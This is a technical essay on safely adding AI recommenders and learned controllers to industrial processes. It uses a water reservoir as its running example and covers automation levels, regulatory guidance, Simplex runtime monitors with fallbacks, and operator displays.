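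Five of the 11 experiments on situation awareness found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. One of those two, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), also found that people and computers did worse when they generated options together than when either did so alone. Designers therefore cannot assume that sharing a task is a safe compromise.

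In 14 of the 18 experiments the participants were students, and critics doubted that the findings would apply to professionals. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the effect with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. A computer helped the crews through test procedures at several degrees of automation. More automation did not harm the crews' response to a fault, and their situation awareness improved on the measure used. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems. In a separate reply to another critic, they sided with Perrow and argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so data from simple tasks cannot predict how people will perform in complex ones.

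Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, object that the simulator study did not properly test the lumberjack effect. The fault was a valve in the plant that failed to close, while the computer helping the operators kept working. The study also had no measure of routine performance, and its measure of awareness recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, not what those readings were. The operators' own ratings did show signs of the effect. These objections are strong, and the one about the valve seems decisive because a computer aid that keeps working during a fault should help operators. But Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they say whether it applies to real work is still an open issue.

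A later experiment on emergency procedures for nuclear plants partly fits the original pattern. Tao (2021) found that a high level of automation gave good performance and lower workload but reduced situation awareness.

It is reasonable to have the AI analyse the situation and leave the choice to operators unless there is a good case for going further, especially where operators may have to take over by hand, although none of this identifies a best level of automation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard takes a similar position. Its *Automation* chapter requires that users have meaningful tasks at every level of automation, because nobody can stay aware of a system's state by watching passively. Clicking "accept" every 15 minutes is not a meaningful task, because it requires no thought about the reservoir.

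### The 2025 joint guidance

CISA and its partner security agencies list added complexity among the risks of using AI. They ask owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and owners should set thresholds at which it does so.

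The guidance's firmest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. They can produce false answers that sound plausible, and developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. A language model might reasonably summarise the reservoir's shift log, but it should not decide whether 2.0 m is enough water to start the peak.

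The agencies also suggest enforcing "read only" access by having the control network push data out to the AI without giving it any lasting access back in. The recommender then cannot command a pump, however badly it fails, and a later update cannot give it that power unnoticed. The operator should also control when AI features built into vendors' equipment are on or off.

The guidance is voluntary and doesn't make clear how much a "human in the loop" has to do. A person might approve every command, or only supervise a machine that acts alone and step in when something looks wrong.

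### Google's cooling system

A well-known argument for the supervising role comes from Google's data centres. In 2016 Google and DeepMind introduced an AI that recommended ways to cool the servers with less energy, which operators then carried out themselves. The operators learned from the recommendations, for example that spreading the cooling load over more machines used less energy. But they also found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the savings were possible without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

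Every five minutes, the AI takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the AI selects the one that should use the least energy while meeting its safety constraints. It sends the chosen actions from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checks them again before carrying them out.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The AI discards actions in which it has low confidence, and both the AI and the local system check each remaining action against limits. The system continuously monitors for violations and maintains constant communication between the cloud and the site. After a violation, it switches automatically to a neutral state. It also transfers control smoothly, keeps conventional rules as a backup, and lets operators override the AI at any time.

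Google also limited the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety and reliability. Even so, Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later, as the system gathered more data. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

These are Google's own figures, and they compare the AI with past performance, not with a well-tuned conventional controller running at the same time. They measure energy per unit of cooling, so they do not mean that a data centre's whole electricity bill fell by 30%. Gamble and Gao do not say how often operators overrode the AI or how often a safeguard stepped in. An assessor would learn more about safety from those rates than from the savings.

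Google researchers have since used a simple linear model to regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor (Lazic and colleagues, *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control*, 2018). After a few hours of exploration, it ran more efficiently than the existing PID controllers. Another Google paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and colleagues, 2022), reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two facilities outside Google's data centres. Savings vary between buildings, but a designer elsewhere would be unwise to budget for 30%.

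Google's case for giving the AI more authority is still strong. A proposal every five minutes makes 288 a day, and a person who had to approve them all would soon approve by habit. Swissgrid's operators also hardly used their Optimizer while it was advisory. When approval has become a formality, letting the AI act directly within tight limits may be safer, because everyone knows that the protection comes from the limits. However, the argument depends on those limits and on conventional rules that can run the cooling whenever the AI stops. Google had both, and giving an AI direct control without them would be risky.

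### An authority level for the reservoir

The reservoir's recommender makes 96 proposals a day, which is also too many for an operator to review carefully. But most of its possible saving depends on how full the reservoir is when the morning peak begins. The designer can have the recommender propose a single target level each evening, with its forecast of the peak, for the operator to accept or change. An ordinary controller then fills the reservoir to that level. The operator has time to think about one decision a night, and the AI only advises.

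If a trial shows that adjusting the target overnight would save noticeably more, the designer could let the AI change it without approval, but only between 3.5 and 4.5 m. On a normal morning, any target in that range leaves at least half a metre of margin against both overflow and shortage. The AI would not issue any of the four unsafe commands in the STPA table, but the ordinary controller still could, so it needs the same analysis. Giving the AI direct control of the pumps would save little more and would allow it to issue all four.

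The range can go out of date. With the new dairy's demand, a reservoir that started the peak at 3.5 m would run short before the peak ended, so the limits need reviewing after any lasting change in the process. The designer should also write down in advance when the AI will lose its authority, so that operators don't have to argue for switching it off while the level is falling. For example, the reservoir might return to its timetable if the forecast underestimates the peak by more than 10% on two mornings in a week.

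## Building a simple fallback and limits around the AI

The timetable can also protect the reservoir while the recommender runs the pumps. A small program checks each command and switches the pumps to the timetable before a shortage becomes unavoidable. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes this arrangement, which engineers call the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) sums it up as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

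### How the architecture works

The Simplex architecture has three parts. A complex controller does the job well, but nobody can verify that it is always right. A fallback controller does the job less well but is simple enough to verify. A runtime monitor decides which of the two commands the equipment. Each control cycle runs as follows:

1. The complex controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
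2. The monitor predicts the state that the process would reach under that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could keep the process within its safe limits from that state onwards. All the states from which it could do so form the recoverable region.
4. If the predicted state lies inside the region, the equipment carries out the command. If it lies outside, or no command arrives in time, the fallback takes over.
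5. The complex controller gets control back once the process is well inside the region again.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Bubble sort is slow but easy to verify, while a faster program may contain undiscovered errors. Sha runs the two separately and allows the fast program only to rearrange the items, not to add, delete or alter them. A small verified routine then checks that the result is in order, and a timer limits how long the fast program may take. If the fast program takes too long or its result fails the check, bubble sort sorts the list instead. For a list of 1,000 items, bubble sort may need about 500,000 comparisons, while the check needs only 999. The result is always correct, whoever wrote the fast program, and never arrives much later than it would with bubble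 sort alone.

*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's, turns this into an exam question. A fast correct program earns an A, a slow correct one earns a B, and a wrong one earns an F. A student is sure he can write bubble sort correctly but has only a 50% chance of getting a faster method right. If he submits both, with a check that switches to bubble sort when the faster method fails, he has a 50% chance of an A and no chance of an F.

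A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there is often no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha proposes checking only whether the process would remain recoverable afterwards. The monitor rejects any command that might lead to an unrecoverable state and accepts all others, so it does not prevent the recommender from wasting electricity.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws (the formulas that turn a pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces) that Boeing developed for the 747 and that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise. Confidence in the secondary controller comes more from experience than from proof, and some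 of that experience may not carry over to a different aircraft.

The unverified component can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A monitor then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Such methods are called runtime assurance, and Simplex is one of them.

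For a designer using AI, the main attraction is that engineers do not have to verify the recommender again every time they retrain it. According to Sha, they do have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback, that both always run on time, and that the fallback works despite every fault the design is meant to withstand. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a monitor. If the fallback constantly has to take over from the recommender, that is a reason to switch the recommender off.

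### Sha's case for spending effort on a backup

Sha also has a mathematical argument for giving some of the development budget to a simple backup. The slides start from three postulates: complexity breeds bugs, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every budget is finite. They then use the standard formula for the probability R that a system runs for a time t without failing, e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. If the failure rate rises with complexity C and falls with development effort E, so that λ = kC ÷ E for some constant k, the formula becomes:

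R = e^(−kCt/E)

This form fits the first two postulates. Greater complexity lowers R, and each doubling of effort adds less than the one before. The third postulate means that two programs must share the effort that would otherwise have gone into one. Setting k, t and C to 1 and the total effort to 10 allows a comparison of three ways to spend the same budget:

| Design | Calculation | Reliability |
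|---|---|---|
| One version with all the effort | e^(−0.1) | 0.905 |
| Three versions with a third of the effort each, using majority voting | Each scores r = e^(−0.3) = 0.741, and at least two are right with probability 3r² − 2r³ | 0.833 |
| Main controller with E = 9, plus a backup with C = 0.1 and E = 1 | 1 − (1 − 0.895) × (1 − 0.905) | 0.990 |

Three versions do worse than one because each gets too little effort. Adding a simple backup does much better. The backup is a tenth as complex, so a tenth of the total effort makes it as reliable as the single version. The chance of failure falls from 9.5% with the single version to 1% with the backup.

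The formula is a plausible assumption rather than a measured law, and the case against voting depends on the numbers put into it. If the total effort is 50 instead of 10, voting scores 0.990 and the single version 0.980. The main controller with a simple backup still scores highest, at 0.9996 with the same nine-to-one split, so the case for a simple backup is stronger than the case against voting.

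The 0.990 also assumes that the controllers fail independently and that switching is perfect. Neither assumption fully holds. Two different designs are unlikely to share a programming error. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern was faults shared by every identical copy of a program and the established defence was to use different designs. But a recommender and a timetable may share a power supply or a level sensor. If a shared sensor fails in 5% of missions, no arrangement of controllers that need it can score above 0.95. The two controllers may also fail in the same unusual conditions, such as a burst main, which makes both the recommender's forecast and the timetable wrong.

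Perfect switching is a strong assumption because the monitor is software too and can have faults of its own. If the monitor is as complex as the backup, takes one unit of effort from the main controller, and causes the whole system to fail whenever it has a fault, the score falls to 0.895, slightly worse than having no backup. With a monitor a tenth as complex as the backup, the score is 0.979. A monitor that only misses some failures does less harm. The original arrangement would still score 0.942 if its monitor missed half of them. The monitor should therefore be the simplest program in the system, and engineers should worry most about faults that make it interfere when it shouldn't.

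### The recoverable region of the reservoir

A system can be within its safe limits when it is already too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall, which has not yet crashed but cannot brake in time. The recoverable region excludes such states, so it is usually smaller than the range between the safe limits.

For the reservoir, the region follows from the pump rates. The morning peak lowers the level by 0.75 m an hour even with all three pumps running, which is why the peak has to start at 3.0 m or more. The fallback is the timetable, with a rule that all three pumps run at night whenever the level is below its 3.5 m target. Three pumps raise the level by 1.75 m an hour at night, which gives the lowest recoverable level at any moment, here rounded up to the next centimetre:

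| Time | Lowest recoverable level |
|---|---|
| One hour before the peak | 1.50 m |
| 30 minutes before | 2.13 m |
| 15 minutes before | 2.57 m |
| Start of the peak | 3.00 m |
| One hour into the peak | 2.25 m |
| End of the peak | 1.50 m |

Suppose the recommender proposes a plan that has the level at 2.6 m when the peak starts. That is within the fixed limits of 1.5 and 5.0 m, but the level would reach its minimum 88 minutes into the peak, whatever anyone did with the pumps. A monitor that receives the whole plan must reject it.

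A monitor that checks only one 15-minute command at a time reaches the same result later. Suppose the level is 2.35 m an hour before the peak and the recommender keeps proposing one pump, which would bring it to 2.6 m. The first two commands pass because three pumps could still raise the level enough afterward. The third would leave the level at 2.54 m with 15 minutes to go, just below the 2.57 m required, so the fallback takes over. It runs all three pumps for the last half-hour, and the level is 3.35 m at the start of the peak and 1.85 m at the end. If the third command had passed, even running three pumps after it would have left the reservoir 2.5 cm short.

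*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the same idea to vehicles. Its monitor checks whether a high-level command leaves enough of the vehicle's budget to finish its mission, while most monitors check for an immediate danger such as a collision.

The region is only as accurate as the model used to calculate it. The peak has to start at 4.5 m if one pump is out of service, at 3.6 m if peak demand is 10% higher than expected, and at 3.75 m if the timer that protects the motors keeps all three pumps off for the first 20 minutes. The 3.0 m figure also assumes that the pumps start immediately, without waiting for a person. A designer should work out such cases before choosing a margin.

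Simple arithmetic is enough here because the state consists of a water level and the time of day. Larger processes are much harder to protect. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that one exact method can handle only about six continuously varying quantities. Its test problems have more than 40, so it uses a neural network to estimate what is safe. This greatly reduced safety violations during training but provided no formal guarantee. A process described by a few quantities is easier to protect, which is another reason to remove unnecessary dependencies.

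Some designs compare the AI with a conventional controller instead of calculating a safe region. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) defines the safety requirement for a learned pump controller relative to the risk of a traditional one, with adjustable strictness. This is useful if the traditional controller has a good record, but it does not show that either controller would operate safely in difficult conditions.

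Fixed limits are still worth having, because they catch absurd commands with almost no code. A reservoir's controller could reject any target outside the permitted range before it reaches the monitor, much as Google's local control system checks commands from the cloud. The protection system stays in place as the last layer, because the monitor may fail and the float switch does not depend on it.

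### Monitors around learned controllers

Two recent studies built such systems on real machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) first tested one on a pendulum balanced on the end of a rotating arm. A small neural network, trained in simulation, controlled the motor every four milliseconds, and a standard linear controller was the fallback. The monitor combined the angles and speeds into an index, where 0 meant balanced and 1 marked the estimated limit for recovery. After a strong push, the network drove the pendulum towards instability, so the monitor switched to the fallback. Once the fallback had restored the balance, the network resumed control.

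The second machine was a wheeled rover that a neural network steered down a corridor about 20 metres long. The monitor measured the distance to obstacles with a laser scanner. As an obstacle got closer, the monitor lowered the speed limit and eventually ordered a stop. A person then had to give permission to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered the stop within 100 milliseconds. In another run, they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyber-attack. The limits slowed the rover where necessary, and it reached the end without a collision.

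Nesti and colleagues kept the neural network in its own isolated software environment on the same computer, with no direct access to the motors. This addresses Sha's requirement that faults in the complex part not corrupt the simple part. They acknowledge that the isolation made the system considerably harder to design and debug. They describe individual runs without giving a failure rate, so the experiments show that the design can work but not how often it would fail.

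In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), a delivery robot had to stay within one metre of its path. The fallback was a simple path-following formula in two versions, and the slower version had a larger recoverable region than the faster one. Software calculated each region in advance, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop. The monitor needed on average only 0.03 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond cycle.

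In an idealised simulation, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs. Predicting one cycle ahead was enough to keep the robot within a metre of its path every time. They then injected faults on the real robot, with different prediction times. Adding up their results for three circular paths and three choices of fallback gives:

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Interventions | Violations of the one-metre limit | Largest deviation |
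|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds (one cycle) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The proof was correct for the model, but the model left out wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. A designer who had stopped at the simulation would have installed a monitor that let the robot stray more than 11 metres. The three violations at 0.5 seconds all occurred when the monitor could choose between the two fallbacks. Neither fallback caused a violation at that setting when used alone, so fallbacks that work separately can still fail in combination.

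Only the last test used a learned controller, a neural network trained to imitate manual driving. With the monitor's look-ahead set to 0.6 seconds, the robot completed three runs on an urban track and never strayed more than 0.41 m. The fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. These results are encouraging, but three runs are too few to estimate how often the system would fail.

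### Switching to the fallback or filtering each command

A monitor can also act as a safety filter, which changes an unsafe command just enough to make it safe instead of handing over control. Half an hour before the peak, with the reservoir at 2.48 m, the recommender's command to run one pump is unsafe. The fallback timetable would run three pumps. A filter would run two, the smallest change that keeps the reservoir recoverable, but fifteen minutes later it would have to run all three. The reservoir would avoid a shortage either way, but the filter would start the peak at 3.16 m with 16 cm to spare, compared with 3.35 m and 35 cm under the fallback.

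The filter follows the recommender as closely as it can, so it gives up less performance but tends to leave the process nearer the safety boundary. Hobbs and colleagues say that modern filters make smooth, minimal corrections, and they count this among the reasons runtime assurance is popular. Jäger and colleagues, who were proposing a switching design themselves, prefer switching. They argue that a filter for a complicated process may have to solve a difficult optimisation problem in every cycle and may not find an answer in time. Near the boundary, small fluctuations can also turn the correction on and off repeatedly, which wears out equipment.

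A third possibility is to blend the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger approaches. This avoids sudden changes, but the two commands can cancel each other out, and Jäger and colleagues think it is hard to prove that blending is safe.

Switching suits the reservoir better because the process is slow, the fallback is cheap to run, and only one controller runs the pumps at a time, so an operator can tell which one it is. A filter that corrects the recommender every night without telling the operator could hide the recommender's decline, as the autopilot on Flight 006 hid the effects of the lost engine. If a designer chooses a filter, the system should count its corrections and show them to the operator.

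### When to hand control back

A monitor that returns control too early may have to take it away again almost immediately. Suppose the recommender keeps proposing to run three pumps at night because electricity is cheap. Above about 4.56 m, another 15 minutes of pumping would overflow the reservoir, so the monitor switches to the timetable, which stops the pumps. The level falls, the monitor returns control, and the recommender starts all three pumps again. This cycle would repeat about once an hour until morning, wearing out the motors.

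The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control to the AI stricter than the condition for taking it away. In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum system, control passed from the neural network to the fallback when the index reached 1 and returned only when the index had fallen to 0.1, a threshold they chose by experiment. Jäger and colleagues tried several return thresholds and found that the choice made no consistent difference, probably because their fallback already brought the robot well inside the region. At the reservoir, the timetable could keep control until the morning peak is over. This would lose at most one night's savings, and the operator would not have to guess when the next change will come.

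### The cost of caution

A recoverable region that is too small makes the monitor intervene when nothing is wrong. Some caution is necessary, because engineers can rarely calculate the exact boundary and an overestimate is more dangerous than an underestimate. But covering several worst cases at once can shrink the region too far. If the reservoir had to cope with the loss of one pump and a peak 10% above normal on the same morning, the water would have to be at 5.1 m when the peak began, which is above the overflow. No state would be recoverable, and the monitor would block the recommender all the time. The designer has to decide which combinations to cover and leave the rest to a larger tank, a spare pump or the operator.

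Nesti and colleagues set the rover's side limits closer than the front ones because the corridor was only about two metres wide, and wider limits would have caused many unnecessary stops. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier monitor for self-driving cars that could respond to an obstacle only with a full stop, even if the obstacle was in another lane. Unnecessary interventions are a safety problem because people are tempted to disable a monitor that keeps interrupting normal work.

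### Shared sensors and shared data

Bansal and colleagues reduce unnecessary braking by letting the monitor use some of the AI's own output. Safety standards usually forbid this, so the researchers work out when it would be acceptable. In their example, the monitor that checks the AI's obstacle detection may use the AI's estimate of lane positions, because an error there does not make the AI miss an obstacle. The monitor must not use anything the AI uses to detect obstacles, because a single error could then make the AI miss one and keep the monitor from noticing.

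This depends on the two functions being independent. Bansal and colleagues take lanes and obstacles from the same end-to-end driving model, and two outputs of one network may well be wrong together. They acknowledge that if both outputs are wrong, their design can be riskier than a monitor that uses no AI output. They also assume that no sensor fails.

The same test rules out using the recommender's demand forecast in the reservoir's monitor. If the forecast were 900 cubic metres an hour, which three pumps can just match, the monitor would accept a plan that started the peak with the water at 1.5 m. The monitor should use a fixed, high estimate of peak demand, which engineers review when the town's consumption changes.

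A shared level sensor would be just as dangerous. If it froze at a high reading, the monitor would allow the pumps to stay off, and the fallback would keep them off if it took over. The rover had a similar weakness because its neural network, monitor and fallback all used distances from the same laser scanner. The reservoir's monitor should read the second sensor that the low-level alarm already needs. When the sensors disagree, the monitor can use the lower reading to guard against a shortage and the higher one to guard against overflow, and alert the operator to the difference.

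### When the fallback is hard to verify

Some processes have no simple fallback. Steering 15 aircraft away from one another, for example, is difficult under any controller. Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, propose a variant called Black-Box Simplex, in which neither controller needs to be verified. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical equipment.)

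The main controller passes its command to the backup, which adds further commands meant to bring the system to a state that is easy to keep safe. A monitor then checks whether the whole sequence is safe. If it is, the equipment carries out the main controller's command, and the monitor stores the rest as an escape plan. If it isn't, the equipment follows the escape plan stored in the previous cycle, regardless of which controller caused the problem. The equipment therefore never follows an unsafe plan, provided that the system starts with a safe one and the monitor's check is correct.

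In simulation, Mehmood and colleagues had 12 robots and then 15 F-16 aircraft cross the middle of a circle at the same time. There were no collisions, and the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart, although the backup included neural networks known to be imperfect. The drawback is a more complex monitor, which needs an accurate model to predict the effects of a whole sequence quickly. This adds difficulty to the part that should be simplest according to Sha's calculation.

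At the reservoir, this would take little extra work. The escape plan could be "run three pumps until the peak ends", and the monitor could check it with a few multiplications. But the reservoir already has a good timetable, so the variant would bring little benefit. It makes more sense where a process has no simple controller but does have a safe place to stop, such as the side of the road for a self-driving car.

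Large general-purpose models make the choice of fallback more urgent, because nobody can verify such a model as a whole. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that these models interpret information and suggest plans without directly controlling the equipment. A Simplex layer with a verified controller would protect the system while it runs. This is a research agenda, not a tested design, but it rightly relies on the verified controller for safety rather than on the model. If engineers can provide neither a fallback they trust nor a check that is fast enough, the AI should only advise.

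## Showing the operator what the AI proposes and why

When an AI only advises, safety depends on whether the operator can tell good advice from bad, often within a minute or two and from a single screen. That screen has to show what the AI proposes, what effect the proposal would have and what it is based on.

### One recommendation on one screen

At 22:00, the reservoir's recommender proposes how full the tank should be when the morning peak begins at 06:00. It forecasts peak demand from tomorrow's temperature and targets a level of 2.0 m at the end of the peak, because water that stands too long loses its chlorine. Tomorrow will be 25 °C, with a peak of 1,200 cubic metres an hour. But the link to the weather service stopped updating during a cold spell, so the recommender still receives a temperature of 10 °C. It therefore forecasts a peak of 1,020 cubic metres an hour and proposes filling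 the tank to only 2.6 m.

A good display for this one recommendation might read as follows:

| Item | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Fill to 2.6 m by 06:00 (the timetable would fill to 3.5 m) |
| Present state | 2.0 m and steady, both level sensors agree, three pumps available |
| Predicted result | With the forecast peak of 1,020: 2.0 m when the peak ends at 08:00 |
| Result without the AI forecast | With the engineers' fixed estimate of 1,200: minimum level at 07:28, with 32 minutes of the peak left |
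| Margin to the safe limits | 0.5 m above the minimum on the forecast, 0.4 m below it on the fixed estimate |
| Inputs | Temperature 10 °C, unchanged for three days: SUSPECT |
| Confidence | Peak between 970 and 1,070. Nine peaks in ten should fall within the stated range, but only 21 of the last 30 did |
| If the operator does nothing | The timetable fills the reservoir to 3.5 m |
| Last chance to correct | Start all three pumps by 05:46 |

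Without the fourth row, the proposal would look fine, because the predicted reservoir level at the end of the peak is half a metre above the minimum. The fourth row is calculated from only the pump rates and a fixed number, so a frozen temperature reading cannot affect it. The inputs row shows why the two predictions differ.

The confidence row includes the forecast's record because a stated confidence of 90% means little if the forecast is right only 70% of the time. Even an accurate record would not reveal tonight's fault, because the software calculates the range from past errors and a frozen input would not widen it.

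If the AI could change the target without approval, the row on doing nothing would have to show 2.6 m instead.

The runtime monitor would reject this plan anyway, using the same fixed estimate, but the operator still needs to see the fault. If the temperature reading had frozen at 17 °C, the recommender would have proposed 3.02 m, and the monitor would have accepted it with 2 cm to spare.

### A model simple enough to work out

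A proposal is easiest to judge when the operator can calculate it by hand. The reservoir's recommender could be one line: fill to 2.0 m plus 6 cm for every degree of tomorrow's temperature. An operator who knows this rule expects 3.5 m before a 25 °C day, so a proposal of 2.6 m looks wrong, and only the temperature can be at fault. The operator can also see what the rule leaves out. It has no term for the new dairy, so anyone who knows about the dairy can see that the target will be too low.

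The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the general case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that a simple model is often about as accurate as a complex one when the data consist of meaningful quantities, as in most process control. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that used a person's age, sex and criminal record to predict rearrest about as well as a proprietary tool used by US courts. She reasoned that many different models usually fit a dataset almost equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple.

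Rudin conceded that a good simple model can take more expertise to build. Her claim is also weaker for images and sound, where a single input means little by itself. A designer can choose between a simple and a complex model for a particular plant by building both and comparing them on the same days. If the complex model is only slightly better, the simple one is probably the safer choice.

People who can see how a simple model works may still miss its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), the best-known study of this problem, reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula and predictions or only its predictions. Those who saw the short formula were better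 at anticipating the model's predictions. But people who saw a formula were worse at correcting the model's large errors on unusual flats, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms.

The researchers suspected that information overload led participants to study the formula and overlook what was unusual about the flat. When a later experiment drew attention to the unusual features, the disadvantage of seeing the formula largely disappeared. The participants were online workers valuing flats they would never see, and an operator who has used the same rule for a year doesn't need to study it each time. The result still supports flagging a strange input directly, as the mock-up does, instead of assuming that operators will notice it if the model is transparent.

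### A complex model with an explanation

If a complex model is clearly more accurate, the designer can keep it and add software that explains each output. A common method, SHAP, divides the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction among the inputs. For example, a complex forecast for the reservoir might have 20 inputs and give 1,020 cubic metres an hour, against an average of 1,100. SHAP might attribute 70 of the 80-cubic-metre difference to low temperature. If the screen also showed the temperature used, an operator who had just come in from a warm evening could suspect that the reading was wrong.

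Rudin mainly objects that such an explanation is a second, simpler model that approximates the first. If it always matched the original, the owner could use it and discard the original. If it matches only 90% of the time, it misleads the operator in the other 10%, and nothing on the screen shows which cases those are. An explanation can also be faithful to the model and still unhelpful. For example, "the forecast is low because it is cold" can correctly describe how the model reached its forecast even when the day is hot.

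*Human-Centered AI for Safe Shuttle Car Routing in Underground Room-and-Pillar Coal Mines* (Pollard, 2026) describes a system in which a neural network recommends routes for the vehicles that carry coal underground, and an icon beside each recommendation opens a SHAP explanation. Six people tested two versions in a simulated mine. They made fewer errors with the second version and followed the recommended route without deviation in 99.3% of tasks, up from 91.8% with the first.

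Pollard counts the stronger agreement as an improvement, but this holds only if the recommendations were right, because a driver who followed a wrong route would also raise the score. The network was trained on synthetic data and did not yet handle complicated detours around blockages well, which is where a driver would most need to disagree. The second version also added sound alerts and better reporting of blockages, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the explanations.

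In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked online participants to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer law-school admission questions. They chose AI systems about as accurate as the participants, so that people and AI could correct each other's mistakes. People with AI help did better than people or AI alone. Adding explanations brought no further gain over showing the AI's confidence, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

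This is the strongest reason to be wary of the second design, although the participants were not operators and the models and explanation methods are now old. An explanation that only argues for the AI's answer can persuade people even when the answer is wrong, so a designer who uses one should test it with both correct and incorrect advice.

A plant can also combine the two kinds of model. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for a simulated formaldehyde plant. A model based on the plant's physical equations recommends a range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A reinforcement-learning component then proposes an exact value, such as 5.6, which the system uses only if it lies within the range. The operator cannot follow how the reinforcement-learning component arrived at 5.6 but can check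 the range, and an error within the range does limited harm.

### A set of options with evidence on each side

A third design presents several options instead of arguing for one. At the reservoir, the screen could offer three targets. Filling to 2.6 m keeps the water freshest but causes a shortage if the peak reaches 1,200. Filling to 3.5 m leaves 2.0 m after such a peak. Filling to 4.5 m leaves 3.0 m and uses the most cheap electricity, but the water stands longest and comes within half a metre of overflowing. The operator has to weigh these options and would probably ask how likely a peak of 1,200 is.

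TenneT's GridOptions is the best-documented case in a real control room. It deals with congestion, when power lines would carry too much current. Operators can often relieve a line at little cost by switching connections at substations to reroute power, but there are far too many combinations to search by hand, as *GridOptions Tool* explains. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026), later work by TenneT researchers and others, compares plans on four criteria, including the number of switching actions and the heaviest line loading if any one piece of equipment fails. A plan with slightly more congestion but two switching actions instead of eight may be better on a busy shift, and operators couldn't see that trade-off from a single overall score.

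*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes how operators work with the tool. They first look at the default plan, which shows what will happen without any intervention. They find the overloaded hours and the affected lines before adding the AI's strategies to the table. After picking a strategy, they check its effect on individual lines in the same way and open a drawing of the substation to see which switches to move. This order is sensible because operators understand the problem before they see a solution.

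All eight senior operators who use GridOptions took part. Each worked through 11 small tasks, and none failed, though four needed some help. The average trust score was 69 out of 100. The usability score was 92 and the workload score was zero, but both come from only three operators, two of whom the researchers chose because they had done well on the tasks. Several of the researchers work for TenneT.

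A more important limit, which Viebahn and colleagues point out, is that the test included no cases where the AI's options were poor. The test shows that operators can use the display, but not that the display helps them catch the AI's mistakes. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), simple switching strategies of this kind could reduce congestion by 10 to 20%, but GridOptions covered only eight substations, and its calculations were too slow for anything but day-ahead planning.

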